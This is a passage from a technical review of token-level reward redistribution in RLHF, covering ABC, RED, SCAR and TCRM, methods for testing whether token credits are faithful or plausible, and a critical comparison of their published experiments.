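If the weight w_t depended only on the prefix before token t, it would multiply the advantages of all possible next tokens by the same number and so preserve their order. In the methods above, however, the weights also depend on the chosen token or on later ones, so the update is generally not the gradient of the expected reward. Making the weights average to 1, a condition similar to the one *RREDCoT* imposes on GRPO variants, doesn't fix this. *ARCA* acknowledges the bias but argues that lower variance may compensate for it. Hu and colleagues prove that their weights bring a local improvement, but only in a simplified model where the policy can adjust each position independently.

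Positive weights do ensure that every token has a positive advantage in a response better than the baseline and a negative advantage in a worse one. This prevents the reversal in the earlier two-token example. With a baseline of 0.9, the same 10% and 90% shares give the second token an advantage of +0.02 if it is A and −0.18 if it is B, so the policy learns to write A.

The guarantee holds for a single response but not for an average over many. *GEAR* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, deliberately gives a token on which the policy differs strongly from a teacher model less weight in a success and more in a failure. Suppose such a token leads to an advantage of +1 in 60% of responses and −1 in the rest, while an alternative token leads to +1 in only 40%. If the first token has a weight of 0.5 in successes and 1.5 in failures, its average weighted advantage is 0.6 × 0.5 −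 0.4 × 1.5 = −0.3. The alternative, with a constant weight of 1, averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the policy shifts towards it even though it succeeds less often.

Even within one response, a positive advantage doesn't ensure that a token's probability will rise. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) proves that in supervised training, nonnegative weights can't reverse the direction of a token's own update. But it adds that the token's probability can still fall, because all tokens share the same parameters and the updates for other tokens can lower it.

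Keeping the sign of each token's advantage the same as the response's also has a drawback. If a good response has an advantage of 2 and contains one rude phrase, a weight of 0.2 reduces the phrase's advantage to 0.4 but can't make it negative, so the phrase is still reinforced. The policy learns to avoid the phrase only if responses without it do better on average. In reasoning tasks, a flawed step that happens to precede a correct answer is reinforced in the same way.

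Splitting the reward, as RED and SCAR do, can penalise such tokens directly. P2T can too, because it adds its token rewards to GRPO's advantage instead of multiplying them. If a correct solution has an advantage of +0.5 and a token in a faulty step has a reward of −0.8, the token's advantage is −0.3. But this can also penalise a sound step that the process reward model misjudges, so Wu and colleagues suggest weighting the token rewards less when that model is less reliable.

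## Testing whether token credits mark the right tokens

Penalising a single token only helps if it is the right token. A higher reward after training is weak evidence of that, because denser rewards can speed up learning even when they are assigned to the wrong tokens. Researchers can also test the credits directly, but they first have to decide what makes a credit correct.

### Three meanings of a correct credit

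A credit is faithful if it reflects what moved the reward model's score. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), faithfulness concerns what the model does rather than what a human would do with the same input. A credit is plausible if it falls on the words a person would identify as the response's strengths or flaws. For learning, however, a credit should match the token's true advantage, which depends on how the policy would have continued after choosing a different token.

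Suppose a prompt asks whether a false claim is true, and the policy answers "Yes", restates the claim and adds a friendly closing sentence. A person would mark the restated claim as the error. But almost every continuation after "Yes" repeats the claim, so most of the drop in expected true reward occurs at "Yes". If the reward model doesn't penalize the error but raises the score for the closing sentence, an attribution faithful to that model credits the closing sentence.

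If a reward model is mistaken, a faithful attribution of its score copies the mistake. For example, when Dou and colleagues edited a prompt so that the response no longer suited it, the reward model's score did not fall. A faithful split would divide that score among the words of the unsuitable response.

Reward models also differ in how they score the same text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how ten of them rank one-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer. If two models score a word differently, credits that faithfully reflect each model will differ too, and they can't both match the same annotator's judgments.

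The true advantage also has this problem, because the outcome in RLHF is the reward model's score. Only a plausibility test compares the credits with something outside the reward model.

### Removing the most credited tokens

The usual test of faithfulness removes tokens from most to least credited and plots the score after each removal as a deletion curve. If the credits are faithful, the score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts from an empty response and adds the most credited tokens first, so a large area is better.

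Two simpler measures use only the k tokens with the highest credits. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output after removing those tokens, and sufficiency is the drop after removing all the others. Faithful credits should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some researchers also check that the credits add up to the score, but any method that satisfies completeness passes this check, even if it credits the wrong tokens.

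The earlier example "not bad, fun", which scores 3, shows how a deletion curve can mislead. Grouping "bad" with "fun" gave Owen values that rank the words "not", "fun", "bad". Removing them in that order gives scores of 3, 0, −2 and 0. With straight lines between these points, the area under the curve is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and no other order gives a smaller area. The more sensible grouping, "not" with "bad", ranks "fun" first and the other two equal. Its area is 0.5 if "not" is removed next and 2.5 if "bad" is. A smaller area counts as better, so the grouping that ignores the grammar gets the better result, because removing "not" and "fun" leaves "bad" on its own, which scores −2.

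Like SCAR and occlusion, the test relies on scores for text with gaps, and it favours methods that calculate credit by removing tokens. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, search directly for credits that give good insertion and deletion curves. They report that these credits also do well on other measures. But a good curve is not independent evidence when the method was designed to produce one.

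*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) used these measures on 100 texts with a small decision model. LIME and two versions of SHAP, which score many combinations of words, consistently did better than occlusion, which removes one word at a time. This gives some support to SCAR's approach over occlusion, though the paper didn't test a reward model.

One version of SHAP was significantly better than the other when the researchers measured changes in log-odds, but the two were indistinguishable when they measured changes in probability. Log-odds are the natural scale for reward models because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that one is preferred to the other.

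P2T uses gradients to estimate the effect of occluding each token, so its faithfulness would be easy to test by replacing each token in a few hundred reasoning steps and comparing the measured effects with the estimates. Wu and colleagues describe their token rewards as high-fidelity, but they support this with accuracy after training and don't compare the estimates with exact occlusion.

### Planting an error

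Another approach is to change a text at a known position and check whether the credits differ most there. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) replaced one concept in an otherwise nearly identical text, for example "spaghetti" with "pancakes" for a user whose profile concerned mornings. The token rewards, computed from a language model's probabilities with and without the profile, differed most at the changed words.

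Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, gives a similar example for reward models. The prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response has 10 where it should have 8. An ordinary reward model's prefix scores fluctuate throughout the response, so the error doesn't stand out. The score from Nikulkov's model, TCRM, drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as later numbers are correct.

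TCRM adds two penalties to the usual training loss, one for the gap between each prefix score and the final score, and one for the gap between neighbouring prefix scores. These penalties train the model to predict its own final score from a partial response, as RED requires. Given only the first half of each response, ordinary reward models picked the preferred one in 48–60% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 58–89% for TCRM.

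In an example from Zhai and colleagues, most of the penalty for a faulty database query falls on the one wrong column. But this is only one example, and the method's developers chose it.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) is a larger test, in which SHAP identified the effects of inserting words more reliably than the effects of deleting them. The researchers applied SHAP to features found in a language model by a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the model's hidden states into many components. When they inserted words that expressed a sentiment, SHAP ranked the affected features above the others 79% of the time. When they deleted such words, the figures were 52% and 51%, hardly better than chance, although a readout of the sentiment registered the deletion correctly in 77% of pairs. They suggest that a deletion changes many features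 by amounts too small to detect.

Omissions are generally hard to assign to tokens. If a summary leaves out the main point of a post, no word in the summary corresponds to the error, so an annotator who highlights words cannot mark it. The true advantage can still assign the loss to a token, such as the end-of-sequence token if the policy would otherwise have gone on to add the missing point.

### Comparing credits with human annotations

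To test plausibility, researchers ask people to mark the words that made a text good or bad, then measure how highly the credits rank those words. Three measures are common:

- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random credits score 0.5.
- Recall at k takes the k highest-ranked words, where k is the number of marked words, and gives the share of marked words among them.
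- Average precision goes down the ranking and, at each marked word, calculates the share of words so far that are marked. It then averages these shares.

The film review that Cao and colleagues use to compare SCAR with ABC can serve as an example. They identify "disturbing to sit through" as a phrase that hurts the sentiment. Suppose an annotator marks these four words as the fault. The review has 16 words, counting the final full stop, and SCAR's five lowest credits are:

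| Rank | Word | SCAR's credit | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sit | −1.8 | yes |
| 2 | through | −0.8 | yes |
| 3 | disturbing | −0.5 | yes |
| 4 | they | −0.2 | no |
| 5 | to | −0.1 | yes |

The 4 marked words and 12 unmarked words form 4 × 12 = 48 pairs. SCAR gives the marked word the lower credit in 47 of them, so the AUC is 47/48 = 0.98. Three of the four lowest credits fall on marked words, which gives a recall of 0.75. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5)/4 = 0.95. These are good results, although SCAR penalises "sit" more than three times as heavily as "disturbing".

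In the same review, ABC puts its credit near the end, giving the final full stop a large share and important earlier words almost none. Cao and colleagues show where the two methods place credit only for this one sentence, and they don't measure it over a larger set of texts.

The most detailed comparisons come from machine translation, where a learned metric gives each translation a single score, much as a reward model scores a response. Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, ran a competition to explain such scores. Up to four annotators per language pair rated each translation and highlighted the errors that explained their rating. A majority vote then decided which words counted as errors, and these made up 12–21% of the words. The table gives the AUC on the translated sentences:

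| Source of the credits | Estonian to English | Romanian to English | Russian to German | German to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| LIME | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Ensemble of gradient methods | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Attention | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Model trained on artificial word labels | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

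Attention did far better than SHAP, which was close to random on two language pairs. The entries explained different metrics, and the one SHAP explained agreed least with the human ratings. But that can't fully explain the differences between methods. For Romanian, the metrics explained by LIME, the gradient ensemble and attention all had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings, yet the methods' AUCs were 0.63, 0.68 and 0.88.

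Fomicheva and colleagues suspect that the gradient methods failed because they assign credit to the input embeddings, which contain no information about context. Whether a word is a translation error depends on the rest of the sentence and on the source text. *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* (2021) likewise found that attributing the score to hidden states located errors much better than altering the input words.

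This doesn't mean attention is more faithful than SHAP. SHAP may have credited words other than the errors because a metric did rely on them. The best attention method also differed from ABC because it multiplied each weight by the size of the value vector, one of the factors that ABC leaves out. Annotators don't fully agree on where the errors are, so even an ideal method would not match all of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.45 and 0.67 for the translated words.

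Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *The Inside Story*, repeated the comparison with stronger metrics, COMET and UniTE, which also use a human reference translation. Professional annotators had marked the errors in translated news and talks. These are the averages over three language pairs:

| Source of the credits | COMET: AUC | COMET: recall at k | UniTE: AUC | UniTE: recall at k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
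| Size of the gradient | 0.582 | 0.250 | 0.606 | 0.257 |
| Attention | 0.608 | 0.268 | 0.659 | 0.342 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.669 | 0.295 | 0.693 | 0.351 |
| Similarity to source and reference | 0.669 | 0.350 | 0.646 | 0.309 |

Multiplying the attention weights by the gradients of the value vectors improved every result, which suggests that ABC loses useful information by using only the attention weights. Rei and colleagues also used only the five best attention heads, whereas ABC averages all the heads in the last layer. Even so, the best methods found only about 35% of the marked words. The best method depended on the metric's architecture, so a method that works for one reward model may not work for another.

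Most of these errors were minor. Rei and colleagues therefore corrupted correct translations to create 2,610 with serious errors, such as a missing negation or a wrong number. For some kinds of error, recall was up to nearly 30% higher than before. Invented content was the easiest to locate. COMET's credits often missed wrong names, numbers and negations, which matches the metric's known failure to penalise such errors severely enough.

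These metrics use XLM-R, an encoder, whereas most current reward models are much larger causal language models, so the figures may not carry over. A test closer to RLHF could use the data from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, for which Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had annotators mark irrelevant and incorrect passages in 2023. Wu and colleagues trained reward models on these labels, but the labels could also be used to check whether ABC, RED or SCAR lowers the reward in the marked passages.

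### Finding the first wrong step

For mathematical reasoning, suitable labels already exist. ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) contains solutions in which annotators marked the first wrong step or found no error. Stopping at the first error makes sense because, according to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), every later step inherits the mistake and so can't be clearly judged correct or incorrect on its own.

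A method has to find the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that a method's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on those without. A method that is right on 60% of the correct solutions and 20% of the faulty ones has an F1 score of 30%, and one that calls every solution correct scores zero.

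Nikulkov ran this test on ABC, making it a rare direct check of where a redistribution method places its credit:

| Method | Labels used in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC, 8 billion parameters | Whole solutions | 24.7% |
| ImplicitPRM, 8 billion parameters | Whole solutions | 43.2% |
| TCRM, 8 billion parameters | Whole solutions | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion parameters | Single steps | 78.3% |

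ImplicitPRM takes its rewards from the ratio between two language models' probabilities. Neither it nor TCRM used step labels, yet both did much better than ABC, so training on whole solutions doesn't by itself explain ABC's low score. ABC's scores ranged from 38.5% on school-level problems to 15.1% on the hardest set.

The test is demanding for ABC. All its credits have the same sign, so the sign can't separate good steps from bad ones, and the researcher has to choose a threshold. ABC can also score low because the reward model is bad at evaluating mathematics, even if the credits accurately reflect how that model reached its score. The 72-billion-parameter model's lead is partly due to its size. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that the strongest model on ProcessBench was one trained on large-scale step labels, and that a model trained on automatically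 generated labels did very badly.

Marking the first error doesn't quite give a policy the signal it needs for learning. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports an average F1 of only 27.7% for a process reward model trained on resampling, which estimates how often a policy reaches the right answer after each step. Sampling noise may explain part of this, but human labels and resampling estimates also measure different things. A policy can make a mistake and later correct it, or take a valid step towards a calculation that it usually gets wrong. Human labels would count only the mistake as a fault, while resampling could assign a larger loss to the valid step.

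*PRMBench* (2025) provides another 83,456 step labels for 6,216 solutions, covering several types of error. However, labels for whole steps can't test P2T's main claim that it finds the important tokens within a step.

### Resampling from a token

Sampling continuations from just before and just after a token gives an estimate of its true advantage. T-SPMO, which Wu and colleagues describe, uses this estimate directly as the token's reward. In the RREDCoT experiments, credits computed by removal or from gradients didn't match these sampled estimates.

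The estimates are noisy, as *ProbePO* (2026) shows for mathematical reasoning. The method samples continuations at a few points in a response and redistributes the response's advantage among the segments between them. The researchers recalculated the advantages for one response with four times as many samples:

| Samples per point | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.34 | −0.41 | +0.72 |
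| 32 | +0.41 | −0.10 | +0.53 |

The signs stayed the same, but the penalty for the middle segment shrank by three-quarters. Each segment had at least 64 tokens. A single token usually has a much smaller effect, so more samples are needed to distinguish that effect from zero.

This noise also limits how well any splitting method can appear to do. If half the variance in the sampled advantages is noise, even the true advantages would correlate with them at only 0.71. A researcher can estimate this limit by sampling two independent sets of continuations and correlating the results.

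## How much depends on where the reward is placed

Few papers test token credits directly, so most evidence about placement comes from comparing trained policies, with uniform splitting as the control. The difference in performance between uniform splitting and the terminal reward measures the effect of spreading the reward, and the difference between ABC or SCAR and uniform splitting measures the effect of placement.

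### Uniform splitting as a control

Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both trained policies with the terminal reward, uniform splitting and ABC on the same three kinds of task. Chan's figures are average rewards during training, and Cao's are average test scores after training:

| Task and source | Terminal reward | Uniform splitting | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Chan and colleagues | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
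| Film reviews, Cao and colleagues | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 8.48 ± 1.60 |
| Summaries, Chan and colleagues | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Summaries, Cao and colleagues | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 2.85 ± 0.21 |
| Helpfulness, Chan and colleagues | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |
| Helpfulness, Cao and colleagues | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 6.59 ± 0.01 |

Spreading the reward evenly had no consistent effect. In Chan's experiments, it lowered the reward on film reviews by 0.61 and raised it on helpfulness by 0.66, which is 86% of ABC's gain on that task. Cao's group reused Chan's code for both tasks but found the opposite, a gain of 0.87 on film reviews and a loss of 0.76 on helpfulness. On summaries, spreading it evenly made almost no difference in either paper.

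Placement has a more consistent effect, since ABC beat uniform splitting in all six rows. If the two were equally good, ABC would win all six only one time in 64. Some of the individual gaps are weak evidence, though. The intervals overlap on Chan's summaries, and on Cao's film reviews the gap is 0.75 while ABC's range is ±1.60. SCAR beat uniform splitting by 1.54 on film reviews, 2.67 on summaries and 1.14 on helpfulness. Uniform splitting achieved 36% of SCAR's gain over the terminal reward on film reviews, 3% on summaries and none on helpfulness, so most of SCAR's gain came from something other than spreading the reward across tokens.

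That doesn't prove that either scheme found the important words. In the example Cao and colleagues print, ABC puts most of its credit near the end of the response, and SCAR always places reward at the end of a phrase when its units are phrases. A policy might benefit from that timing regardless of which words get the credit. In the shuffling test on MRTPO, moving the weights to random tokens removed the whole gain, which is better evidence that the choice of tokens matters. However, MRTPO weights advantages from verifiers and doesn't split a reward model's score.

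In Chan's test with longer film reviews, uniform splitting was enough to prevent the collapses that occurred with the terminal reward. Chan and colleagues conclude that uniform splitting can be useful for long responses even though it adds no information.

### Fast learning and good final policies

The two papers may differ on helpfulness partly because Chan and colleagues average results over training, which favours methods that learn quickly even if others catch up later. Chan and colleagues expected ABC to improve speed and stability more than final performance, because the best policy is the same with or without it.

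Both groups used the same reward model for this task, so their scores are on the same scale. With the terminal reward, the score averaged 5.78 during Chan's training and reached 6.93 by the end of Cao's. The corresponding figures are 6.55 and 6.59 for ABC, and 6.44 and 6.17 for uniform splitting. One possible explanation is that models trained with the terminal reward learn more slowly but end with higher scores. The runs weren't identical, though, so testing this would require plotting the average and final scores for the same runs.

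It doesn't explain the film-review results. For that task, Cao and colleagues used batches of 128 responses instead of 16 and limited the reviews to 16–24 tokens. Either change could have affected how uniform splitting compared with the terminal reward.

Response length could also have contributed to the helpfulness result. Uniform splitting and ABC can both give PPO the wrong signal about when to end a response, and helpfulness was the only one of Cao's tasks that allowed large differences in length. It was also the only one where these two methods finished below the terminal reward. SCAR has the same theoretical weakness but finished above the terminal reward, so length can't be the only factor.

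### Adding noise to RED's rewards

Li and colleagues didn't include uniform splitting among their baselines, so their main results can't show how much of RED's gain comes from spreading the reward and how much from where it is placed. But they did test how much RED depends on accurate token rewards, by adding random noise to them on Nectar without changing the return. At a strength of 1.0, where the noise varied as much as the response's own token rewards, RED still beat the terminal reward.

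This shows that RED tolerates errors, but not that placement is irrelevant. At that strength, the noisy rewards still correlate with the originals at about 0.71. Suppose the token rewards in a response average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. A token with a reward of 0.3 then receives between 0.1 and 0.5 about 95% of the time, so it usually still stands out. A stricter test would increase the noise until it was much larger than the original rewards. If RED kept its lead then, the lead couldn't come from good placement.

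The noise also averages out over training, unlike a systematic error such as extra credit for full stops. Li et al. argue that a poor split can still train a good policy, yet they blame ABC's poor results on attention weights that misplace the credit. Both claims could hold if the errors RED adds average out and ABC's don't.

In a separate check, 20 people each looked at ten responses with RED's token rewards and judged whether the most important words had reasonable rewards. They approved 97% of the examples. Li and colleagues do not report a comparable figure for ABC or for shuffled rewards, so it is unclear how often people would approve a poor split.

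### ABC in other researchers' experiments

ABC did much worse in the RED experiments than in Chan's. The GPT-4 lead again compares each policy with the supervised model:

| Task and model | Score at start | Score, PPO | Score, ABC | GPT-4 lead, PPO | GPT-4 lead, ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 12.5 | −24.5 |
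| TL;DR, LLaMA | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 59.5 | 57.0 |

ABC scored below ordinary PPO in every row. With LLaMA3 on Nectar, it scored slightly below the model it started from, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the starting model. The summarization results are less clear, because the score gaps are small and GPT-4 rated ABC above PPO with LLaMA. ABC also lowered RLOO's scores, from −0.079 to −0.724 on Nectar and from 0.202 to 0.197 on TL;DR.

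Other papers report results between these and Chan's. Koo and colleagues found that attention-based rewards scored slightly higher than the terminal reward on both datasets. In Chen's experiments, S2T-RLHF beat the terminal reward by a larger margin than it beat ABC with all three policies, which suggests that ABC did better than the terminal reward.

The SCAR experiments allow another indirect comparison between ABC and the terminal reward. The judge preferred SCAR to ABC in 60.3% of cases on summaries and 54.9% on helpfulness, and preferred SCAR to the terminal reward in 61.2% and 56.3%. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judge's choices, ABC would beat the terminal reward only about 51% of the time on each task. Chan and colleagues measured 69% on helpfulness. Language-model judges aren't always consistent across different pairs, but the difference is large.

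### Why the results for ABC differ

Variable response length is the explanation that best fits the pattern. Responses on Nectar can exceed 1,000 tokens, and ABC's losses were much larger there than on summaries. ABC did well in Chan's test of long reviews, but each review had to fall within a range of 10 to 20 tokens, so the policy had little to gain from stopping too early or too late. Comparing the average response lengths of policies trained with PPO and ABC would be a simple way to check this.

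Attention patterns also differ between reward models. One model's last layer may attend to relevant words and another's to punctuation. The score's zero point matters for ABC too, because a negative score makes every ABC reward negative. Most of LLaMA's scores on Nectar were probably negative at the start of training. But LLaMA3 started with an average score of 2.513 and ABC still failed, so negative scores can't be the whole explanation.

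The training set-ups also differed considerably. Chan and colleagues adjusted the KL coefficient during training, while Li and colleagues kept it fixed at a tenth of Chan's starting value. Li and colleagues also added a supervised loss that trains the policy to reproduce example responses, with a weight of 8 for LLaMA and 1 for the newer models. ABC can weaken the signal for tokens late in a response, and the supervised loss might then dominate the updates for those tokens.

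A small difference in the code could also have a large effect. Chan and colleagues mention only in a footnote that ABC rescales the attention weights on the response. If a programmer leaves out the rescaling and 90% of the attention is on the prompt, then with α = 1 the response receives only a tenth of its score. This has the same effect on the best policy as making the KL penalty ten times as strong. There is no evidence that Li's group made this mistake, and GPT-4's results with LLaMA3 count against it. A policy held close to its starting point should produce many ties, but only 19.5% of the comparisons were ties.

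### The quality of the experiments

The policies in the ABC, RED and SCAR papers have at most 8 billion parameters. The papers also report few repeated runs. The ABC paper reports ten runs of the film-review task, the SCAR paper averages over five seeds, and the RED paper gives no error ranges for its main scores. On film reviews, results with ABC varied less than results with the terminal reward in the ABC paper, but almost twice as much in the SCAR paper.

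An experiment with five runs per method can miss quite large effects. In Cao's film-review results, the standard deviation for the terminal reward is 0.86. If individual runs vary that much, an experiment would need about 21 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.75. With five runs per method, the true difference would have to be about 1.5 for the same chance of detection.

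The baselines received little tuning. Chan and Cao used the same PPO settings for every method, which favours whichever method those settings suit. Li and colleagues write that finding the best α can take several experiments, and ordinary PPO has no α to tune. Their results also suggest that one PPO baseline was weak. On Nectar with LLaMA, direct preference optimization reached a test score of 1.940, compared with PPO's 1.455, although PPO, unlike direct preference optimization, trains on that score.

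Success is usually measured mainly by the score that the policy was trained to raise, and the differences are much smaller under other judges. With LLaMA on Nectar, RED scored 3.9 points higher than ABC. By the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would prefer RED's response 98% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, RED's response won 44.5% of comparisons and ABC's won 37.5%. If there were 200 comparisons, RED won 89 and ABC won 75, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

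Only Cao and colleagues compared methods by computing time, and they ran each method only once. Comparing ABC and RED with PPO at equal numbers of training steps is reasonable because they add little computation, but SCAR adds too much for that comparison to be reasonable.

Some of the published details are also unreliable. In the RED paper, the noise test used LLaMA according to the text but LLaMA3 according to the figure caption. GPT-4's wins, ties and losses for ABC on Nectar with LLaMA add up to only 90.5%. The listed top-k of 1 is probably a misprint, because it would make the policy always choose its most probable token, so RLOO's four sampled responses would be identical and provide no training signal.

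All of these comparisons come from papers that introduce their own redistribution method. Shuyuan Zhang, a co-author of SCAR, reprints its results in a research proposal without new runs. The closest thing to a replication is Cao and colleagues' attempt to rerun Chan's experiments. They reproduced ABC's lead over the terminal reward on film reviews but not on helpfulness. On summaries, they had difficulty reproducing the results and switched to different code, with a smaller policy and a new reward model.

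### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would add a control that keeps everything about a split except its match with the words. For ABC, this could mean taking the attention weights from another response of the same length and multiplying them by the current response's score. The credit would be as concentrated and as close to the end as usual, but its placement would be unrelated to the words. Shuffling the weights would be a weaker control because it averages out to uniform splitting and so loses ABC's tendency to give late tokens more credit.

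RED could use the prefix scores of an unrelated response and correct the total at the last token. Those scores wouldn't depend on the policy's choice of token, so PPO would still rank the choices correctly. SCAR could likewise use an unrelated response's credits, but this would also remove the bias of whole-response credit. This version of SCAR could therefore beat the original for a reason unrelated to placement.

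The experiment would compare these methods:

| Method | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Terminal reward, λ = 0.95 | The usual baseline |
| Terminal reward, λ = 1 | The effect of removing GAE's decay |
| Uniform splitting | The effect of spreading the reward |
| ABC, RED and SCAR with borrowed credits | The effect of each scheme's timing and concentration |
| ABC, RED and SCAR | The effect of matching the credit to the words |

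Every method would use the same policy, reward model and total score, and the same number of trials to tune its learning rate and KL coefficient. Researchers would run each method with a critic initialized from the reward model and with one that isn't. One task would fix the response length and another would let it vary, to reveal any errors in when the policy ends its responses.

The main outcome should be based on human judgments, or on scores from a second reward model trained on separate comparisons, with policies matched for KL divergence and computing time. Experiments with GPT-2 on film reviews take little enough compute to allow 20 or more runs per method. The methods that still differ could then be tested on a larger model and longer responses.

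If ABC, RED and SCAR did no better with their own credits than with borrowed ones, developers could use uniform splitting or a higher λ and skip the attribution. If their own credits did better, the gap would show how much it helps to choose which words get the credit. On a task with very short responses, researchers could also estimate each token's true advantage by sampling and use it as the reward, which would show how much a better split could still improve results.
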